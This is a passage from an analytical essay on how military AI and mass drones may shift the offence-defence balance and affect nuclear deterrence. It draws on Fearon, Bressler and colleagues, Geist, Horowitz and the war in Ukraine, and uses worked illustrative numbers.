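| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous: arming for safety looks like preparing to attack, and attacks pay | Arming still worries rivals, but all can be safe at once |
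| Weapons look different | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but aggressors can still profit | Safest |

Military AI mostly belongs in the top row, because nobody can tell by looking at a data centre whether its software is used to guide interceptors or plan an invasion.

An advantage to attacking first also makes cheap fighting more dangerous, as Fearon showed in his 1995 article. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, but whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.6. If war costs each side 0.15 of what is at stake, each expects 0.45 from attacking first, so an equal split satisfies both. If machines cut that cost to 0.05, each expects 0.55, and no division gives both that much. Bargaining fails when striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than C, the two sides' combined cost of war. Here it raises the chance by 0.2, from 0.4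 to 0.6, so a deal is possible when C is 0.3 but not when C is 0.1.

### Why the balance is hard to measure

Scholars define the offence-defence balance differently. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, list several definitions, including the ease of conquering territory, the features of weapons and the relative cost of the forces each side needs. Some scholars count only technology, while others add geography and military doctrine. They also disagree about whether the balance applies to a single campaign or to a whole war.

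Doctrine can matter as much as equipment. Germany grouped its tanks in independent divisions that advanced quickly ahead of the infantry and encircled the enemy. The same tanks would have been much less useful in attack if Germany had spread them among infantry divisions and made them keep pace with men on foot.

Many weapons serve both offence and defence. The TB2 drone helped Azerbaijan take territory in 2020 and Ukraine defend its own in 2022. Even an air-defence missile can support an invasion. In 1973 Egyptian missiles protected the army that crossed the Suez Canal to attack Israeli positions.

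Bressler and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as everything, apart from the quantity of arms, that makes an attacker more likely to win, so they don't have to classify weapons as offensive or defensive. This definition is consistent, but governments cannot observe the advantage before a war and have to guess. They have often thought attack easier than it was, and that mistake can start a war as easily as a real advantage can. Austria-Hungary expected a quick victory over Serbia in 1914, as Germany did over the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did over Iran in 1980.

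These objections are reasons not to describe a whole period as favouring attack or defence, but researchers can still ask whether a particular weapon, used in large numbers on a particular front, makes it harder to advance.

### When both sides have more weapons

AI may give both sides many more drones and air-defence batteries, even if it does little to change how one drone fares against one battery. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied such increases in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), using simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. They found that, in each case, more investment by both sides favours attack when investment is low and defence when it is high.

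Suppose, for example, that a border has 100 sectors and each air-defence battery stops every drone that enters its sector. The attacker doesn't know where the batteries are, so it spreads its drones evenly.

| Drones | Batteries | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 80 | 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

At first, most of the extra drones meet no defence. Once the batteries cover half the border, each new battery protects the defender more than each new drone helps the attacker. The same reasoning applies to software. If attacker and defender each independently find half the flaws in a program, and the defender repairs those it finds, the attacker can exploit a quarter of the flaws. If each finds 90 percent, the attacker can exploit only 9 percent.

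The result depends on how many drones a battery can stop at once. If it could stop only one, an attacker could send all 100 through one sector and lose one. Better reconnaissance also prolongs the attacker's advantage. If AI showed the attacker where the gaps were, all 80 drones in the fourth row would get through instead of 16, though a complete defence would still stop every drone. Cheap drones therefore favour the defender only if it can cover nearly everything that matters and its defences don't run out of ammunition.

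### Why a large offensive advantage may be better than a small one

Most scholars have concluded that the easier it is to attack, the worse off states are. Bressler and colleagues argue that this is true only up to a point. In their model, two identical states decide how much to arm and whether to attack. If they fight, the winner eliminates the loser, takes over its resources and never has to arm again. As the attacker's advantage grows, the states' welfare first falls and then rises.

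The following figures are invented. Each state has an income of 100 a year and would value ruling the other's territory at 50 a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the loser gets nothing. For simplicity, the cost of the war, including arms, is spread over the winner's later years.

| Balance | What happens | Average yearly value to each state |
|---|---|---|
| Defence much easier | Peace, with 5 a year spent on arms | 95 |
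| Neither much easier | Peace, with 40 a year spent on arms | 60 |
| Neither much easier | Long war, costing the winner 50 a year | 50 |
| Attack much easier | Short war, costing the winner 10 a year | 70 |

On the left of the curve, where attacking is hardest, a small army is enough to deter an attack. As attacking gets easier, each state has to spend more on deterrence, even in peacetime. The bottom of the curve is near the point where neither attack nor defence has an advantage. Extra weapons affect the outcome of a war most there, so states that fight put the largest share of their resources into the war. Beyond that point, attacking matters more than having a slightly larger army, so states arm less. Wars also end after fewer operations because they rarely reach a stalemate.

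The model's main historical example is Japan, where warlords fought for over a century because none could conquer and hold much territory. New forms of military organisation and new technology then let three successive leaders unify the country, and more than 250 years of peace followed. In China, the state of Qin conquered its rivals in nine years.

Whether this is an improvement depends heavily on how one weighs the outcomes. The figure of 70 is the average of 140 for the winner and nothing for the loser, and a government that put survival first would prefer the expensive peace. The model also has only two states, whereas a real winner would usually have other rivals to arm against. Bressler and colleagues themselves stress that states do best when defence has a large advantage, and that a voluntary federation would save the same military spending without a war.

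Nuclear powers also cannot reach the right-hand side of the curve as long as the loser can retaliate. The left-hand side is more relevant to AI. If cheap drones make a well-defended border somewhat easier to cross, both neighbours may have to spend more to stay at peace.

### Massed drones in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best available test of how large numbers of drones affect a ground war. Fearon writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that drones helped Ukraine stall Russian advances. He guesses that AI will favour defence on land more generally. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting expose them, and he sees no reason why these improvements should help attackers as much in suppressing the defenders' fire. Defenders might also get remotely controlled mines.

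The movement of the front broadly fits this. In September 2022, before either army had many small attack drones, Ukraine retook thousands of square kilometres around Kharkiv within weeks. In all of 2024, Russia captured roughly 4,000 square kilometres, less than 1 percent of Ukraine, and suffered very heavy casualties. If Ukraine used four million drones a year along a front of about 1,000 kilometres, that would be about 11 per kilometre each day. Soldiers and vehicles can hardly gather unseen for an attack under that many drones.

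But drones are only one reason for the slow advance. Both armies have also relied on minefields, trenches and artillery, and the fighting around Bakhmut was already slow in the winter of 2022–23. Ukraine's breakthrough near Kharkiv was easier because Russia held its lines there with few troops. In August 2024, when both sides had plenty of drones, Ukraine still captured a large area of Russia's Kursk region in a surprise attack on a weakly defended border. Russia's later drone attacks on the roads that supplied those Ukrainian troops helped it retake the area. Drones seem to hurt whichever side has to move in the open, which is usually the attacker, though defenders also have to bring up food and ammunition.

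Drones can make territory harder to take while making distant targets, such as parked aircraft, easier to destroy. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack bombers at their airfields.

Software could also favour either attack or defence. Fearon points out that if each side may have broken into the other's military networks, neither can be sure that a complicated operation will work, which should make both slightly more reluctant to attack. If one side alone could fix all its weaknesses and shut down the other's communications, it could attack much more effectively, at least for a while. He also thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. To reduce that risk, the United States could put more of its missiles on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers that are hard to find.

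### How AI might threaten nuclear retaliation

The two sides would lose far more in a nuclear war than the disputed prize is worth, so the risk of war in the one-offer model is zero, however uncertain A is about B's strength. Nuclear deterrence therefore matters more than the balance on any battlefield.

Real nuclear powers do have dangerous confrontations. Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. The United States is 15 times richer than Russia but still can't force it to do whatever Washington wants, according to the summary of an interview with two analysts, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*. North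 Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous.

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate. States protect these forces mainly by hiding them in submarines or moving them on trucks. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how AI might expose both. Drones could watch for mobile launchers, while sensors could detect submarines in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Software could combine the reports almost immediately, and fast, accurate missiles could then strike. Cyberattacks and other non-nuclear weapons might also disable a state's ability to retaliate, which *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* identifies as a possible incentive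 for pre-emption.

Missile defence would add to the danger. Suppose B has 100 warheads. If A can destroy half of them in a surprise attack and shoot down 20 percent of the rest, 40 reach their targets. If AI lets A destroy 90 percent and shoot down 80 percent of the rest, only two do. B might then fear that A no longer took its threat to retaliate seriously. In a crisis, B would be under pressure to launch before it lost its weapons, and A, knowing this, would also have a reason to strike early.

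Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last of them went on its first patrol, sensing would be 50 years ahead of the level once expected at the end of that submarine's service.

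The example is only illustrative, and a century of progress in sensing might not make submarines easy to find. Horowitz points out that underwater drones have little room for batteries and that signals travel badly through water. Watching even the narrow passages would take a very large number of sensors. Faster research could also produce quieter submarines and better decoys. But a navy can replace its sensors much sooner than a rival can replace a fleet of submarines built to last for decades, so the rival could fall behind for a time.

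Mobile launchers are a different problem because they can drive away after a drone sees them and before a missile arrives. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour for 20 minutes could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If drones and faster weapons cut the delay to two minutes, the area would shrink to about 13 square kilometres. AI would help most if it could track every launcher continuously until the strike, but it would have to do so across a large country whose army was trying to hide them.

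### Why more data may not be enough

Edward Geist, a RAND analyst, argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that no computer can be relied on to clear away the fog of war. One of his two reasons, as Lin (2025) explains in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, is that the data may be false. An enemy can plant misleading reports and sensors can fail, so an analyst needs some way to decide which data to ignore, and more data of the same doubtful quality won't provide one.

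The other reason is the amount of computation involved. Suppose three satellites pass over a region in turn and each sees ten identical trucks. There are about 13 trillion ways to match the trucks across the three sets of pictures. If the enemy adds ten convincing dummies, the number rises to about 6 followed by 36 zeros. Software can often find a good answer quickly without checking every possibility, but in the hardest cases the time needed can grow faster than any increase in computing power.

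Lin acknowledges that useful systems are still possible. The theory concerns worst cases, which a commander may never meet, and programs can also produce answers that are nearly the best. Such an answer may be good enough for finding tanks, but not for a disarming strike. If a plan found 11 of a rival's 12 missile submarines, the twelfth could still destroy several cities.

Geist also argues that B would develop countermeasures as A learned to find B's weapons, a point Lin thinks most analysts overlook. B knows its own forces better than A does, so it can simulate A's attack and test countermeasures that A knows nothing about. In the past, air forces responded to radar by flying low and scattering strips of metal, and states responded to missile defences by building missiles that carried several warheads. AI could help B design new countermeasures.

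### Fearon's reply

Fearon argues that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence only if it made possible either a strike that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. He thinks neither is likely, even with an AI far more capable than people.

His first argument is that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on a real enemy. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, and thousands of machines and people would have to do their jobs correctly. Suppose the plan has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must succeed. If each step works 99.9 percent of the time, the plan works only 37 percent of the time. If each works 99.99 percent of the time, the plan works about 90 percent of the time. Without realistic tests, A's leaders could not tell which figure was right. An AI could run simulations, but these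 would rest on the same untested assumptions.

Decoys make mobile launchers harder to destroy, at little cost to the defender. If B has 50 mobile launchers and A has 500 warheads to use against them, A can aim ten at each. If B adds 1,000 decoys that A can't distinguish from the real launchers, A can aim at fewer than half of the 1,050 targets. On average, about 26 launchers would survive even if every warhead hit its target.

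B can also act at random. If its commanders roll dice each night to decide which of 20 tunnels will shelter a launcher, no amount of intelligence gives A better than a 1 in 20 chance of predicting the right one. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that even a perfect intelligence can lose a war against an unpredictable opponent. A could still watch the launcher drive into the tunnel, so B also needs to hide it from A's sensors.

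Cyberattacks might disable B's weapons without destroying them. Fearon proposes isolating nuclear control systems more strictly from outside networks, and protecting the radio messages they still need with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. Damage to communications would also usually be temporary, so A would have to attack physically or overthrow B's government before B recovered.

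A perfect missile defence would be harder still. B could use missiles that change course unpredictably, surround its warheads with decoys, or simply fire more missiles. It could also deliver warheads without missiles. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into a rival's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs, or hide them on the seabed or in distant orbits. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. If submarines became easy to detect at sea, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of an enemy's navy.

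This is a strong case against any plan that requires a leader to be confident of a disarming strike, but it is less reassuring about the years when states would be adapting. A nuclear weapon hidden in a foreign city would be very hard to guard and could cause a war if anyone found it. Fearon accepts that AI might weaken some states' existing forces, and that an arms race to restore them could be costly and dangerous.

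Pimpale (2026) warns in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could endanger the mutual deterrence that has restrained great powers since the late 1950s. B can use Fearon's countermeasures without having equally good AI, but it needs time to put them in place. A state that discovered a rival's weakness before the rival did might therefore have an advantage for months or years, although it still could not test the whole attack.

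### Uncertainty as a deterrent

If neither side can be sure how AI would affect a nuclear war, that uncertainty might deter both from attacking. Suppose A holds half of a disputed prize and would gain the other half by disarming B, but would lose 50 times the value of the prize if B retaliated. Attacking is worthwhile for A only if it is more than 99 percent sure of success. If A thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 90 or 100 percent, its overall chance is 95 percent, so it does not attack. It would have attacked if it had known the chance was 100 percent.

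Geist expects AI to make this kind of doubt common, because it will help states deceive each other. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of a "fog of war machine", which would make disarming strikes less reliable and so help deterrence hold. Such a machine might insert false images into a satellite's data or send out underwater drones that sound like missile submarines. Both armies in Ukraine already use many decoys that imitate the appearance, heat and radar signals of real equipment.

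Geist writes of a world dominated by deception that "it is far from obvious what its consequences may be." According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, uncertainty about the nuclear balance may discourage a first strike, but it may also lead states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively. Deception could also make a state doubt its own forces. For example, a fake order in a commander's voice might leave officers unsure whether to obey a real one.

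Horowitz expects people to trust a new military system too much at first, too little after some failures, and about the right amount once they have experience with it. He thinks the early period is the most dangerous, because leaders might take risks in a crisis while relying on surveillance that is worse than they think.

Uncertainty therefore deters leaders least when they don't recognise how uncertain they are. In the example above, a leader whose advisers put the chance of success at 99.5 percent would attack, and the officials in Friedman's survey were often wrong when they felt certain. Still, a leader would need so much confidence to strike first that ordinary optimism would rarely be enough. Fearon also doubts that many leaders would see enough political advantage in a first strike to attempt one deliberately.

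### Real and feared disarming strikes

A must be nearly certain of success before it attacks, but B may act on a much smaller risk. If B's leaders think there is a 10 percent chance that A could destroy their nuclear forces, they have good reason to respond, even though A would never attack at those odds. Because striking first would still bring terrible retaliation, B is more likely to respond by building more weapons, spreading them out or preparing to launch them as soon as its sensors indicate an attack.

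Launching on warning is the most dangerous of these. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors. A state can survive such an error if it waits for the first explosions, but may not if it launches on warning. If a serious false alarm occurs in 5 percent of crises, and officers mistake 5 percent of those alarms for a real attack, ten crises carry about a 2.5 percent chance of nuclear war by mistake.

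AI could reduce this risk by detecting launches sooner and giving leaders more time to check. But the early-warning software would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there have been no real ones. Officers who trusted it too much might also fail to question its warnings, as Petrov questioned his system's. Horowitz argues that states with secure forces have little reason to take such risks, while those that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. In 2022 North Korea declared that if an attack endangered its command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately".

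Fear of a capability can create some of the same dangers as the capability itself. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are upgrading their arsenals to close gaps they perceive in deterrence. Each upgrade may look to the others like preparation for a first strike, as in the security dilemma Jervis describes.

A can do little to calm such fears even if it has no disarming capability. It can't prove that it doesn't know where B's submarines are, and a submarine's crew may not notice if someone is following them. B can partly reassure itself by hunting its own submarines with the best sensors and software it has. But if A is far ahead in AI, B's failure to find them is only weak evidence that A couldn't.
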